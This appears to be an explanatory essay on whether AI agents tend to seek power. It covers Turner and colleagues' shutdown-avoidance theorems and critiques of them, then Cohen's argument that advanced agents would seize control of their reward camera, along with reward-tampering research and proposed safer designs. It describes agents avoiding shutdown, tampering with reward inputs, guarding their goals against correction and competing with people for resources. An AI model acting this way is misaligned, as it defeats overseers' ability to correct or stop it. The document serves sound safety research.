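P(some outcome other than x is optimal) ≥most P(x is optimal)

If the agent can stay in at least three places, the reverse doesn't hold. This isn't surprising when there are a thousand such places, since there is usually no reason for a particular one to be the best.

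The corollary concerns where the agent ends up, not where it goes on the way. A robot might often pass through the middle of a room without settling there. The off state is different because it has no exit, so an agent that enters it stays there. The corollary therefore applies to shutdown, because an agent whose best long-run outcome lies anywhere else has to avoid the off state completely.

The paper illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man, in which the player moves around a maze and dies on touching a ghost. Turner and colleagues keep the rules of movement but discard the usual score, so that any reward function is possible. After a death, the game stays forever on a "game over" screen that shows the final position. In the situation they consider, going left means immediate death, and the other directions lead to thousands of other long-run outcomes. By the corollary, the best policies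 for most reward functions don't go left, even though most of these functions don't resemble Pac-Man's score.

The other outcomes include other "game over" screens, each of which counts as a separate state. So an optimal policy might avoid the ghost now and die later in a position with a higher reward. The result shows only that dying immediately is usually a poor choice.

### How strong is the tendency?

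The theorems establish the direction of the tendency but not its size, since "at least as many" could mean a bare majority or nearly all. The robot's case is small enough that we can calculate the size exactly. The calculation below uses the paper's list of long-run outcomes but isn't from the paper. It assumes independent random rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting.

Let the left-hand desk be worth a, the left-hand window b, the off state c, the right-hand desk d and the right-hand window e. The hallway and the entrances don't matter. Going left yields the larger of a and (a + b)/2, switching off yields c, and going right yields the larger of d and e.

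The off state, the right-hand desk and the right-hand window each offer a single reward forever, so each is equally likely to be the best option. Going right is therefore optimal twice as often as switching off, and we only need to calculate the probability that switching off is optimal.

Suppose the off state is worth x. The chance that both right-hand rewards are lower is x². The chance that going left yields less than x is 3x²/2 if x is at most 1/2, and 2x − x²/2 − 1/2 if x is larger. Multiplying the two chances and averaging over all values of x gives the probability that the off state is optimal, which is 113/480, or about 0.24. Going right is optimal with twice that probability, 113/240, or about 0.47. Going left is optimal with probability 47/160, or about 0.29.

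| First move | Long-run choices worth making | POWER after the move | Probability that the move is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Desk, or window | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| Left | Desk, or half desk and half window | 0.58 | 0.29 |
| Off | Off | 0.50 | 0.24 |

If the robot could also stay at the left-hand window, there would be five equally good resting places, and the probabilities would be 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Without that option, the probability of going left falls from 0.4 to 0.29.

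In this example, optimal policies tend to avoid shutdown only because later rewards count. As γ approaches 0, only the next state matters, and each of the three moves has a one-in-three chance of being optimal.

Even a perfectly patient robot switches itself off almost a quarter of the time, so its tendency to avoid shutdown is fairly weak. The figure falls as the environment grows, as the earlier count with twenty rooms showed. Turner and colleagues suspect that more complex environments generally create stronger incentives to seek power, but they leave the question open. They ask, for example, whether an environment with a million suitable ways of swapping states must produce a stronger tendency than an environment with only one.

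### What the environment has to be like

The theorems are exact, but they apply only when several conditions hold:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in.
- Reward depends only on the state.
- The agent follows an optimal policy for its reward function.
- Swapping states turns one set of options into part of another, with matching probabilities and, if the agent discounts the future, matching timing.

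Turner and colleagues say that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal, though they expect their main conclusions to carry over. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later studied agents that don't act optimally. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) objects that such theorems make substantial assumptions about the decisions an agent faces. It looks for a more general account based on decision trees, where the final outcome matters instead of a stream of rewards.

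The symmetry condition is the hardest to check by eye. It holds most clearly at an irreversible fork, where two actions lead to separate parts of the environment and one part contains a copy of the other. For a patient agent, the action that leads to the larger part tends to be optimal and to give it more POWER. Shutdown often creates such a fork, because an agent that is off can't reach anything else. The paper also argues that many simulated environments have repeated structure, such as several similar rooms, which makes copies easy to find.

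Randomness can easily break the symmetry, as a critic showed in an online discussion of the paper by making one Pac-Man ghost move at random. A player who walks into a ghost now can still be certain of one particular "game over" screen, but every other long-run outcome is a mixture of screens, because the final positions depend on the random ghost. No swap of states turns a certainty into a mixture, so Corollary 6.14 doesn't apply. Staying alive may still be best for most reward functions, but this theorem no longer proves it. The paper acknowledges that irregular randomness makes the symmetry condition hard to satisfy.

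### When more POWER is not the better choice

An optimal agent does not always head for the state with the most POWER. Turner originally took an early version of the theorem to mean roughly that it does, until Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out the mistake. In a correction, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, Turner explains the mistake with an example about education. A student can go to college, which leads to one of two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. After trade school, the student can still go to college.

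Trade school gives the student more POWER, because all three careers remain possible. But if each career is equally likely to be the best, the student should usually go straight to college, because two of the three careers require college and trade school would only delay them.

An appendix to the 2021 paper proves the general point with a small environment of this kind. One move leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and the other to a state with 2/3, yet the move to the state with less POWER is optimal twice as often. The two measures can rank moves differently because POWER is an average of how much the agent can get, whereas the probability of being optimal depends only on how often a move is best.

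The critic's version of this objection uses the example of a car on a one-way street. Suppose there are five parking spaces in a row, and the car can stay where it is or drive on but never reverse. POWER is highest at the first space, because the car can still reach all five from there. With no discounting and independent random rewards between 0 and 1, POWER is 5/6 at the first space and 4/5 at the second. But the first space is the best of the five only one time in five, so driving on, which reduces POWER, is optimal the other four times.

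Turner replied that the theorem doesn't apply to that choice. A car that stays put can still reach every space it could reach by driving on, so the two sets of outcomes overlap. The theorem does show that the car usually ends up somewhere other than the last space, which is true. His reply defends the theorem but concedes that keeping options open isn't always the best policy. The critic also complained that readers needed about twenty definitions to work out which environments qualify, and Turner agreed that the paper should have described them more simply.

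Reversible actions raise the same difficulty. If the robot could walk back from the left-hand room to the hallway, going left would no longer rule out the right-hand room, so the options behind the two doors would overlap. The paper has a separate result for such cases. If the agent can move between two states in either direction in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most (1 − γ) times the range of possible rewards. For a patient agent with γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, such a reversible step changes POWER by at most 0.01.

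The claims can be narrow, as a disagreement about a vase shows. The paper suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because it could break the vase later but could never mend it. The critic pointed out that for every reward function that favours an intact vase, another favours a broken one, so there is no general tendency to protect vases. Turner answered that the claim was only about breaking the vase immediately, and accepted that many optimal policies might break it eventually. Similarly, an agent with a reason to avoid the off state now may have a reason to enter it later.

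### Shutdown by someone else

In the hallway, the robot controls its own switch, and the theorem concerns whether the robot uses it. Turner and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion in their discussion, that agents of this kind would generally stop people from deactivating them if they physically could. For the theorem to support this conclusion, the environment has to include the person at the switch, how that person behaves, and some action by which the agent could interfere. The theorem applies if interfering makes a larger set of long-run outcomes available and the symmetry condition holds. If the agent cannot interfere, its policy does not affect whether someone switches it off.

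Turner and colleagues go further and conjecture that patient agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Their model has only one agent, and POWER measures only what that agent can achieve. In a world with many agents, one agent's gain might well be another's loss, but the researchers say they don't yet formally understand if, when or why seeking POWER tends to disempower others.

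## What "most reward functions" means, and whether training draws from them

The theorem shows that at least as many reward functions in each orbit favour keeping options open as favour giving them up. Whether we can infer anything about a real robot from this depends on where its reward function comes from, and developers don't choose reward functions at random.

### One vote each

Turner and colleagues compare an orbit to an electorate in which every reward function has one vote, a way of counting known as the counting measure. They acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some reward functions in an orbit than others.

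In the simplest version of the hallway, four of the six arrangements of the rewards favour a room, and two favour the off state. Suppose a developer wants a robot that turns itself off, and manages to choose one of those two arrangements 90% of the time. The robot then turns itself off 90% of the time, even though the theorem is still true and four of the six arrangements still favour a room.

The theorem also covers probability distributions over reward functions, but it does so by counting shuffled copies of a distribution. If the developer's choices are spread evenly within the 90% and within the remaining 10%, the distribution has two other copies, one favouring arrangements where the kitchen is worth the most and the other favouring those where the workshop is. Under either, the robot turns itself off only 5% of the time. The robot therefore usually stays on under two of the three distributions,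 but the theorem doesn't show which of the three matches the developer.

### How finely we describe the world

The size of the majority depends on how many final outcomes there are. If shutdown is one of N outcomes and each is equally likely to be the best, shutdown is optimal with probability 1/N. But N depends on how the modeler chooses to describe the world.

Suppose each room has ten spots where the robot can stand and a lamp it can turn on or off. The robot can also choose which way to face when it shuts down.

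| What the description records | Outcomes in the rooms | Off outcomes | Chance that shutting down is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The room | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| The room and the spot | 20 | 1 | 1/21 |
| The room, the spot and the lamp | 40 | 1 | 1/41 |
| All of these, and the direction the robot faces when off, in degrees | 40 | 360 | 9/10 |

The robot and the building are the same in every row. Turner and colleagues use both kinds of description. Their robot has a single off state, while each of Pac-Man's "game over" screens is a separate state.

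A finer description changes the chance here because the calculation gives every outcome its own independent reward. If the reward depended only on which room the robot was in, the chance would stay at 1/3 however finely we described the spots and the lamp. Real reward functions are usually more like this, because developers reward a few things they can measure, such as dust collected or games won, rather than setting a separate number for each of a trillion states. If we shuffle the rewards of a robot that earns a point for each gram of dust, nearly every result is a list of numbers that follows no rule and nobody would write down.

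Taking the count literally also leads to odd predictions. Suppose we return to the simplest description, with one outcome for each room, and add a die to the workshop floor. A robot that can turn the die has six outcomes in the workshop, one in the kitchen and one in the off state. The workshop is then the best choice in six cases out of eight, though nobody would expect a dishwashing robot to move there because of a die.

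### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this dependence on description into an objection. Suppose we replace the robot's off state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The robot can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. Each state stands for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of the options in either room. By the theorem, most reward functions then favour Dreamland over either room, at every discount rate. For example, with two rooms of one outcome each and 98 states in Dreamland, a patient robot with independent random rewards enters Dreamland 98% of the time. The same reasoning that implied most agents would avoid shutdown also implies that most would enter Dreamland.

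Thorstad thinks that a defender of the theorem has two possible responses, and that each has a problem. The defender could accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers could easily fix the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and would value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy for this second response, but it means that the number of states doesn't settle what the agent will do, and the original argument about shutdown relied on that number.

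The first response is a little better than it sounds, because a fix that works for most reward functions still leaves the rest. But a defender can do more with the second. Goals like making paperclips or calculating digits of pi give the same score to every state in which the agent only counts sheep, but different scores to different states of the outside world. So perhaps we should count outcomes as distinct only if plausible goals score them differently. Dreamland would then count as one outcome and the outside world as a great many.

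This seems right, and it fits the intuition behind Omohundro's chess robot. But it depends on a claim about which goals are plausible, which the theorem can't supply because it treats every shuffle of the rewards alike.

### Shuffled values and the old lady

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn very little about an agent by shuffling its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. Thorstad calls this the "motivational inertness" of such shuffles.

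Suppose Thorstad can either help an old lady cross the street or rob her, and values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives the values of someone who would rather rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have turned out that way. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, a crime is the best option in 18 of the 24 ways to arrange the four numbers, compared with one of two before. But having more crimes to choose from hardly makes Thorstad more likely to commit one.

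The same goes for a robot that values the off state at 3, the desk and window in the left-hand room at 2 each, and those in the right-hand room at 1 each. It will turn itself off, but if we swap the values of the off state and the right-hand window, it will go right instead. This should worry us only if slightly different training could easily have produced the swapped values. Turner and colleagues' model doesn't include training, so we can't use it to find out whether that's true. Thorstad doubts that it is, provided that the agent has a reasonable ability to learn values and its training environment is reasonably well chosen.

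Turner and colleagues anticipate part of this objection. They say that, without further information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. They acknowledge that we do have such information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that designers may still find it hard to specify one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

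In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, an earlier version of the argument, Thorstad (2024) answers that this difficulty needs a separate argument. A theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers shows at most that they should use some judgement. That is fair as a criticism of the theorem, since counting the unsafe reward functions doesn't show how hard they are to avoid.

A simpler reason designers might miss the safe reward functions is that people build robots to do things. A vacuum cleaner rewarded for each gram of dust it collects gets nothing while it is off, so the obvious reward function favours staying on. Developers' choices could therefore favour avoiding shutdown even more strongly than the count of reward functions does. But a developer who noticed the problem could reward the robot for letting people turn it off, and the theorem doesn't establish how well that would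 work.

The comparison with the old lady also has a weakness, because it relies on a human conscience. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent could learn morality far from perfectly and still reliably conclude that shutting itself down was better than disempowering humanity. Someone who accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis could agree and add that the agent might not care. Thorstad's 2024 paper treats moral understanding and moral motivation separately. Its evidence that existing systems can reproduce many humanlike moral judgements is about understanding. On motivation, Thorstad says only that anyone who expects superintelligent agents to be unmoved by moral reasons has to argue for that view.

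### Gallow's random desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow grants the random draw that Thorstad objects to. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and supposes that, unless someone designs her desires carefully, we should treat them as a random sample from all possible desires. Gallow then asks what we could still predict about her choices.

Sia's desires are a list of numbers, one for each way the world might turn out. She chooses the act with the highest expected value. Gallow makes three main assumptions about the numbers:

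- We expect the same number, on average, for every possible world.
- Each number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as the same amount below it.
- Learning the numbers for some worlds tells us nothing about the numbers for others.

Each possible world includes a record of what Sia did, so she can care about the act itself as well as its results. She might dislike taking time away from calculating pi to seize a power plant. The rewards of Turner and colleagues' robot depend only on states, so it can't have such a preference unless the states record its actions.

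These assumptions imply that, in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two acts. If her only options are to seize the power plant or leave it alone, each has a probability of one half. That isn't reassuring, but it isn't a bias towards power. With three or more options, some can be more likely than others, though Gallow proves that each of n options has a probability of at least 1/2^(n−1), which is 25% for three options.

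Gallow finds three biases. One is towards acts that leave less to chance, though this result needs the further assumption that the numbers all come from the same bell curve. The value of an uncertain act is an average over several worlds, and averages are rarely extreme, so such an act is less often the best or the worst. Gallow measures how little an act leaves to chance by squaring the probability of each world, adding the squares and taking the square root. A certain outcome scores 1, and a coin toss between two worlds scores about 0.71. If Sia can choose one certain outcome or either of two such coin tosses, the certain outcome is best about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

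Sia also tends to preserve her desires. Suppose she will soon choose between two prizes, but could first adopt new desires that would make her take the first. If she keeps her present desires, she gets whichever prize she prefers. She may also care about the change itself, but if the values of the possible outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is still better two times out of three.

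The remaining bias is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia is offered a different prize on each of ten days, and the game ends when she takes one. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so she will usually wait. The same effect makes a patient robot avoid the off state when there are many other states it could stay in.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list: surviving, becoming smarter, improving technology and acquiring resources. Becoming smarter might even leave more to chance, because Sia can't foresee what her smarter self will choose.

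A bias towards more choices also differs from a bias towards staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, if Sia commits to a plan at the start, she is much more likely to play roulette, because more of the possible plans begin that way.

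Gallow concludes that the three biases give at most weak support to Bostrom's claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. Even if a bias favours a harmful act, that act may still be improbable. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they aren't likely to say either.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* is more favourable to instrumental convergence. It defines several kinds of power using decision trees and finds that each is a convergent goal to some degree. Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions. Gallow notes that if power means the ability to pursue your ends at no cost, it is trivially useful, but so are free birthday candles, and nobody concludes from this that superintelligent machines will collect them.

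Gallow's even odds between any two acts can also be misleading. Suppose Sia has a hundred complete plans, 90 of which begin with earning money. If each plan is equally likely to be the best, Sia would still begin by earning money 90% of the time. So resources could still be a convergent means if having them makes many more plans possible. In an online exchange about early actions that allow more choices later, Gallow said that two of the biases conflict, because more plans begin with such an action but those plans are less predictable. Gallow had "no idea" which bias would be stronger in the case under discussion.

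The assumption that worlds have independent values is the least realistic of the three. Someone who wants a clean house will value two clean houses similarly, even if the chairs are in different places. But Gallow asks anyone who objects to the random draw to say which probability distribution to use instead.

### Weighting reward functions by simplicity

One possible answer is to give simpler reward functions more weight, as universal intelligence does for environments. Each reward function R then has a weight of 2^(−K(R)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity.

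The derivation below tests whether reward functions that favor power-seeking are still the majority under these weights. It uses the method of pairing reward functions from Turner and colleagues' paper, but it does not appear there. Turner has sketched a similar argument online.

Call a reward function power-seeking if it favours the action with more options, and call it yielding if it favours the action with fewer. Let p be the shuffle that the theorem uses to turn every yielding reward function R into a power-seeking one, written pR. A program for pR can consist of the shortest program for R, the shortest program for p, and a fixed set of instructions for moving the rewards around. If those instructions take c bits, then:

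K(pR) ≤ K(R) + K(p) + c

The weight of pR is therefore at least 2^(−(K(p) + c)) times the weight of R. No two yielding reward functions have the same partner. We can add up the weights of all the partners without counting any of them twice:

power-seeking weight ≥ 2^(−(K(p) + c)) × yielding weight

For example, if K(p) + c is 10, the power-seeking reward functions together have at least 1/1,024 of the weight of the yielding ones, which doesn't guarantee them a majority. The counting measure's guarantee of at least a tie no longer holds, because a yielding reward function might be much simpler than its partner.

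The guarantee also depends on the layout of the environment. If two rooms are identical, a short program can swap them. Swapping a thousand arbitrary pairs of states out of a million takes a program of about 30,000 bits, which makes the guaranteed fraction about 2^(−30,000), too small to be useful.

The true share could be much higher than this minimum, because several shuffles may work and some power-seeking reward functions aren't the partner of any yielding one. But weighting reward functions by simplicity can eliminate even a huge majority. Suppose a world has a million states in which the robot could stay forever, one of which is the off state, and the only reward functions considered are those that give 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else. If each function counts equally, the off state is best for only one in a million.

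Suppose the off state is first on the list of states, so that a program can specify it in very few bits, while a typical other state takes about 20 bits more. The reward function that favours the off state then has about a million times the weight of one that favours a typical other state. There are about a million of these other reward functions, so their combined weight is roughly equal to that of the one favouring the off state. This balance changes little if we split each of the other states in two, because that doubles the number of other reward functions but adds about one bit to each, which halves their weights. Simplicity weights are therefore less sensitive than a count of reward functions to how finely we describe the world.

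Some of the simplest reward functions favour neither side. For example, if every state gives 0 reward, every policy is optimal. Such functions may make up much of the total weight, so the functions that favour not yielding could far outweigh those that favour yielding without holding a majority of the total.

The choice of reference machine matters here too, as Leike and Hutter showed for universal intelligence. A machine could be contrived to give nearly all the weight to reward functions that favour shutdown, or to those that favour staying on.

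Training adjusts a particular system on particular tasks, so any goals it produces must be compatible with good performance on those tasks. Neither the equal count nor the simplicity weights describe this process. Simplicity may influence which of the compatible goals a system ends up with, but so may the system's design and the order in which it learns. To apply the theorem to trained systems, a defender would have to show that training tends to produce power-seeking goals.

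## The argument that advanced agents would take control of their own reward

To apply the power-seeking theorems to a real agent, we need to know where its goals come from. The other half of premise 1 avoids this difficulty because it allows for designers who reward exactly the right thing. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward*, argue that an advanced agent would still take control of whatever process delivers its reward. Their argument concerns an agent that plans over the long term and must learn its goal from its rewards.

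### The box and the camera

Suppose a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that is always an accurate measure of how good the world is. A camera points at the box. A program reads the number from the camera's image and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent starts without a model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the reward.

In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says we can't just tell an agent to make the world better because nobody knows how to turn that sentence into a program that chooses actions accordingly. So information about the goal has to reach the agent through a physical device, such as a camera or a keyboard.

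After a while, two hypotheses fit everything the agent has seen. The box hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box, and the camera hypothesis is that it equals the number the camera records. The two numbers have always been the same, so the agent can't use past rewards to tell which hypothesis is right.

The agent could test the two hypotheses with a sheet of paper. If the box shows 0.6 and the agent holds a paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera, it receives a reward of 1 rather than 0.6, which refutes the box hypothesis. No experiment of this kind could refute the camera hypothesis, because every reward the agent receives has come through the camera. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent can never separate the message from what the message refers to.

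From then on, the agent tries to maximise the number the camera reads. A sheet of paper in front of the camera would work only until people took it down or switched the agent off. *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, a short account by Cohen and Hutter in The Conversation, argues that asteroids, cosmic rays and people could all damage the camera, and that more energy could always reduce the risk a little further. The agent would therefore compete with us for all the usable energy on Earth.

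The designers might try to prevent this by covering the camera themselves a few times and pressing a button that means "this reward doesn't count". Cohen replies that a slightly longer hypothesis would still fit, in which the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the button. He leaves open whether designers could add enough such complications to make an agent disregard the camera hypothesis.

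### The six assumptions

The argument's first assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent can form hypotheses about an unfamiliar environment, including the source of the agent's reward, at least as well as a person can. A person can think of both the box hypothesis and the camera hypothesis, so the agent can too.

An agent could consider both and never test them. The next assumption is that an advanced agent probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on that understanding. A simplified calculation, which isn't from the paper, shows when a test is worthwhile. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 a step on either hypothesis, and an experiment takes one step and earns nothing. Let p be the probability that the agent gives to the camera hypothesis, and T the number of future steps it cares about. If the camera hypothesis is right and the agent can keep control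 of the camera, it gains 0.4 a step. The experiment is worthwhile if:

p × 0.4 × T > 0.6, or p × T > 1.5

If p is one in a hundred, the agent should experiment as long as it cares about more than 150 steps. If p is one in a billion, it should experiment only if it cares about more than 1.5 billion steps.

So the argument also has to assume that p isn't tiny. In the paper's terms, the assumption is that the agent has no large inductive bias against the camera hypothesis, meaning it doesn't assign the hypothesis an extremely low probability before seeing any evidence. Under simplicity weights, if the camera hypothesis needs ten more bits than the box hypothesis, p is about one in a thousand and a horizon of about 1,500 steps is enough. If it needs 40 more bits, the horizon has to be more than 1.6 trillion steps.

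The fourth assumption is that the agent can run such an experiment while giving up little reward. Cohen thinks this is very likely for an agent that acts in the real world, because a brilliant agent can search a huge range of possible experiments to find a suitable one.

These four assumptions imply only that the agent would believe the camera hypothesis. To conclude that it would take over, Cohen and colleagues also assume that an agent with enough available actions can probably achieve anything that we can't find a theoretical argument to rule out. Here, that means gaining enough control over the world to secure the reward permanently.

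The interviewer objected that the agent could more easily edit the memory cell that stores its reward. Cohen answered that people might still shut the computer down the next day. An agent that cares about the long run would need to protect the memory cell for the same reason it would need to protect the camera.

The last assumption is that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably beat a less capable opponent in any contest it could win. People and the agent would compete for resources such as energy, which people would use to grow food and the agent would use for its defences. Using other AI systems as guards may not help. Cohen argues that if the guards also learn from rewards, the advanced agent can offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse.

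This argument is not a theorem like those of Turner and colleagues, whose conclusions follow by proof in any environment that meets their conditions. Several of its six assumptions contain the word "likely" or "probably", and the uncertainty compounds. If each had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about 26%. If only the first four held for an agent, it might cover the camera with a sheet of paper but be unable to stop anyone from switching it off.

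### Why breadth matters more than skill

Cohen's argument depends on how general an agent is, whereas the theorems apply equally to optimal policies in worlds of eight states and worlds of billions. In his main example, an agent plays a series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it has to spend its first few attempts at each game finding out what earns reward and the rest earning it. An agent that didn't treat its rewards as evidence about its goal would do badly.

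A measure that covers all environments includes tasks like this, so to score highly an agent must be able to investigate where reward comes from and then pursue it. Cohen argues that an agent that had found this strategy useful in new games would at least consider it elsewhere, and would find that it works there too.

An agent that has only played chess is different, even if it plays far better than any person. The hypothesis that reward comes from winning is short. The alternative has to describe a planet, a computer on it that simulates a chess game, and a memory cell that records who won. This takes many extra bits, so p is negligible and the agent never experiments. It would also struggle to design an experiment, because it can only move pieces. But an agent that does varied work in the world already needs a model of computers, cameras and people, so the camera hypothesis takes few extra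 bits.

This makes reward intervention the most direct link between general performance and danger. It supports premise 3 because the abilities that raise an agent's score also make it more likely to find and test the camera hypothesis. But a high score doesn't guarantee that all six assumptions hold. Whether the agent can experiment without losing much reward, and whether it can gain control of its surroundings, also depend on where its developers deploy it and how far ahead it plans. Although AIXI maximises reward by definition, researchers dispute whether trained systems pursue reward at all.

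Even for AIXI, the conclusion depends partly on the choice of reference machine. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, write that AIXI would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its own reward, and that this follows straightforwardly from its instruction to maximise reward. But on a contrived reference machine that makes the camera hypothesis enormously long, AIXI might never test that hypothesis.

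### The delusion box and causal diagrams

Researchers had studied formal versions of this problem before 2022. Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau introduced the delusion box in 2011. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) describes it as something a highly capable AI builds around itself and its reward function to control all of the reward function's inputs. The sheet of paper in front of the camera is a crude example.

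Everitt and colleagues call this input tampering. For example, a self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. They distinguish this from reward function tampering, in which the agent changes the program that calculates the reward. Some versions of Super Mario contain a bug that lets a player run arbitrary code by making certain moves, and a capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

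If an agent shares a camera with its reward function, using a delusion box to fool the reward function also blinds the agent. The incentive to tamper is stronger if the reward function has a separate camera.

Everitt and colleagues draw a causal influence diagram to find out when an agent has a reason to tamper. The diagram contains the agent's actions, its rewards and everything relevant in between, with arrows from causes to effects. By their definition, an agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it can do so and doing so would raise its reward. An agent can therefore have such a goal only if a chain of arrows runs from an action, through that thing, to a reward.

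In the box example, one chain runs from the agent's actions to the state of the world, then to the box, the camera and the reward. Another runs from its actions straight to the camera and then to the reward, and the designers would like to remove it. If a chain is missing, the agent can't have the goal of influencing its reward that way, but the presence of a chain doesn't show that the agent has that goal. So the diagrams can show that a design gives the agent no incentive to tamper, whereas Cohen's argument is meant to show that an ordinary agent would act on such an incentive.

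Everitt and colleagues' running example is a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step its reward is:

d × (diamonds in the goal area) + r × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so d should be 1 and r should be −1. The program mistakenly starts out rewarding rocks instead. If the agent visits the user's square, the user corrects the values. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on a particular square. A standard reward maximiser sets both to 1 and collects both diamonds and rocks.

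One remedy is to have the agent judge all its plans by the reward function it has now. In symbols, a standard agent at time k maximises the first of these sums, and the modified agent maximises the second:

Σ R(S_t; Θ_t)

Σ R(S_t; Θ_k)

S_t is the state at a future time t, and Θ_t is the settings of the reward function at that time, such as d and r. In the second sum, the agent uses the current settings throughout, so it gains nothing by changing later settings to give more reward.

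With this remedy, however, the agent has an incentive to protect its present settings if it predicts that its later actions will follow the later ones. In the grid, it avoids the user and keeps collecting rocks, which is an example of Bostrom's goal preservation. Everitt and colleagues also describe an agent that plans as if its present settings will govern all its later actions. This agent has no incentive to avoid the user or seek them out, and in their example it ends up collecting diamonds as intended. The result assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that rewards depend only on the state of the world.

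Neither agent is safe from input tampering. In another version of the grid, the agent can cover its camera lens with pictures of diamonds, and an unchanged reward function will count them as diamonds. Everitt and colleagues take up Bill Hibbard's suggestion that the reward should depend on what the agent believes about the world, not on what its camera shows. An agent that has taped a picture to its own lens knows that it hasn't collected a diamond. This approach works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent's observations at least sometimes reveal whether it has done the task. Cohen has objected that designers would also need to give the agent a perfect model of the world, which nobody knows how to write.

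### What the safer designs cost

Cohen looks for designs that make at least one of the six assumptions false. None can score higher than AIXI on universal intelligence, but they differ in what they lose.

**Short horizons.** By the same calculation as before, an agent that cares only about its next five rewards should experiment only if it thinks the camera hypothesis is more than 30% likely. Even if it does experiment, it has no use for a plan that takes years. Cohen is fairly comfortable with a horizon of an hour, but warns that the agent might extend it by tampering with the clock. The safety of a short horizon would then depend on how long it takes to break the clock rather than to conquer the world.

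An agent with a one-hour horizon can still learn from everything that happened in earlier hours, but it won't give up reward now for more reward after the hour ends. Suppose an environment gives a reward of either 0.1 an hour from the start, or nothing for a week and then 1 an hour permanently. The agent always takes the 0.1. Many of the most valuable tasks, such as running a company or a long research project, also require giving up early reward for a larger one later.

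**Confinement.** The 2020 paper combines a short horizon with a sealed room. A human operator sits inside with the computer, asks questions and gives rewards. The episode ends when the operator opens the door, and the agent maximizes only the rewards it receives during the episode. Its advice can therefore affect the outside world only after it has received all of those rewards.

Cohen and colleagues prove that this agent eventually does about as well as a human mentor who sometimes acts in its place. For any margin, however small, it falls short of the mentor by more than that margin in only finitely many episodes. They also prove that as the agent's penalty for world models that use a lot of memory increases, the probability that it eventually plans only with harmless models approaches 1. A harmless model is, roughly, one in which the agent can't gain reward by affecting the outside world.

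For the safety result, Cohen and colleagues assume that any accurate model without this property needs more memory than a true model of the room. As evidence, they found that memory use grew with the size of the environment among the better agents on a public leaderboard. This falls far short of showing that the assumption holds for a highly advanced agent.

The agent's usefulness depends on what the operator can understand, remember and carry out of the room. The agent might also learn to give convincing answers instead of correct ones. Cohen accepts that risk because a bad answer isn't a catastrophe, so researchers could keep adjusting the system until it worked. The algorithm needs far too much computation to run.

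**Pessimism.** Cohen has also designed a theoretical agent that considers several plausible models of the world and judges each plan by the worst of their predictions. Suppose ordinary work earns 0.6 in every model, while a new plan earns 0.9 in two models and 0.3 in a third. An agent that gave the models equal weight would expect 0.7 from the new plan and adopt it. The pessimistic agent would score the plan at 0.3 and continue its ordinary work. It would reject the sheet of paper for the same reason if any of its models predicted a bad result.

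When every option looks bad, the pessimist asks a human mentor to act for it, and it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. Cohen expects it could do better, because many improvements look good in every plausible model. But the caution that keeps it from seizing the camera also rules out some useful new ideas, and more pessimism rules out more. Marc Rigter and colleagues have used a similar principle to build a practical system that learns from a fixed set of past data. Cohen thinks it plausible that a larger version could be both safe and better than people.

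An agent that only imitates people, by predicting what a person would do and then doing it, has no reason to take control of its reward. Cohen would prefer developers to stop at imitation, although this keeps the agent's abilities close to those of the people it copies.

In quantilisation, an idea from Jessica Taylor, the agent picks from the best tenth, or the best thousandth, of what a person might do, rather than copying a typical human action. Cohen points out a difficulty when that fraction is very small. In an unfamiliar situation, a sensible imitator might give a strange plan a probability of one in a million because it can't rule the plan out. If the agent picks from the best trillionth, it could choose that plan every time, even though no person would.

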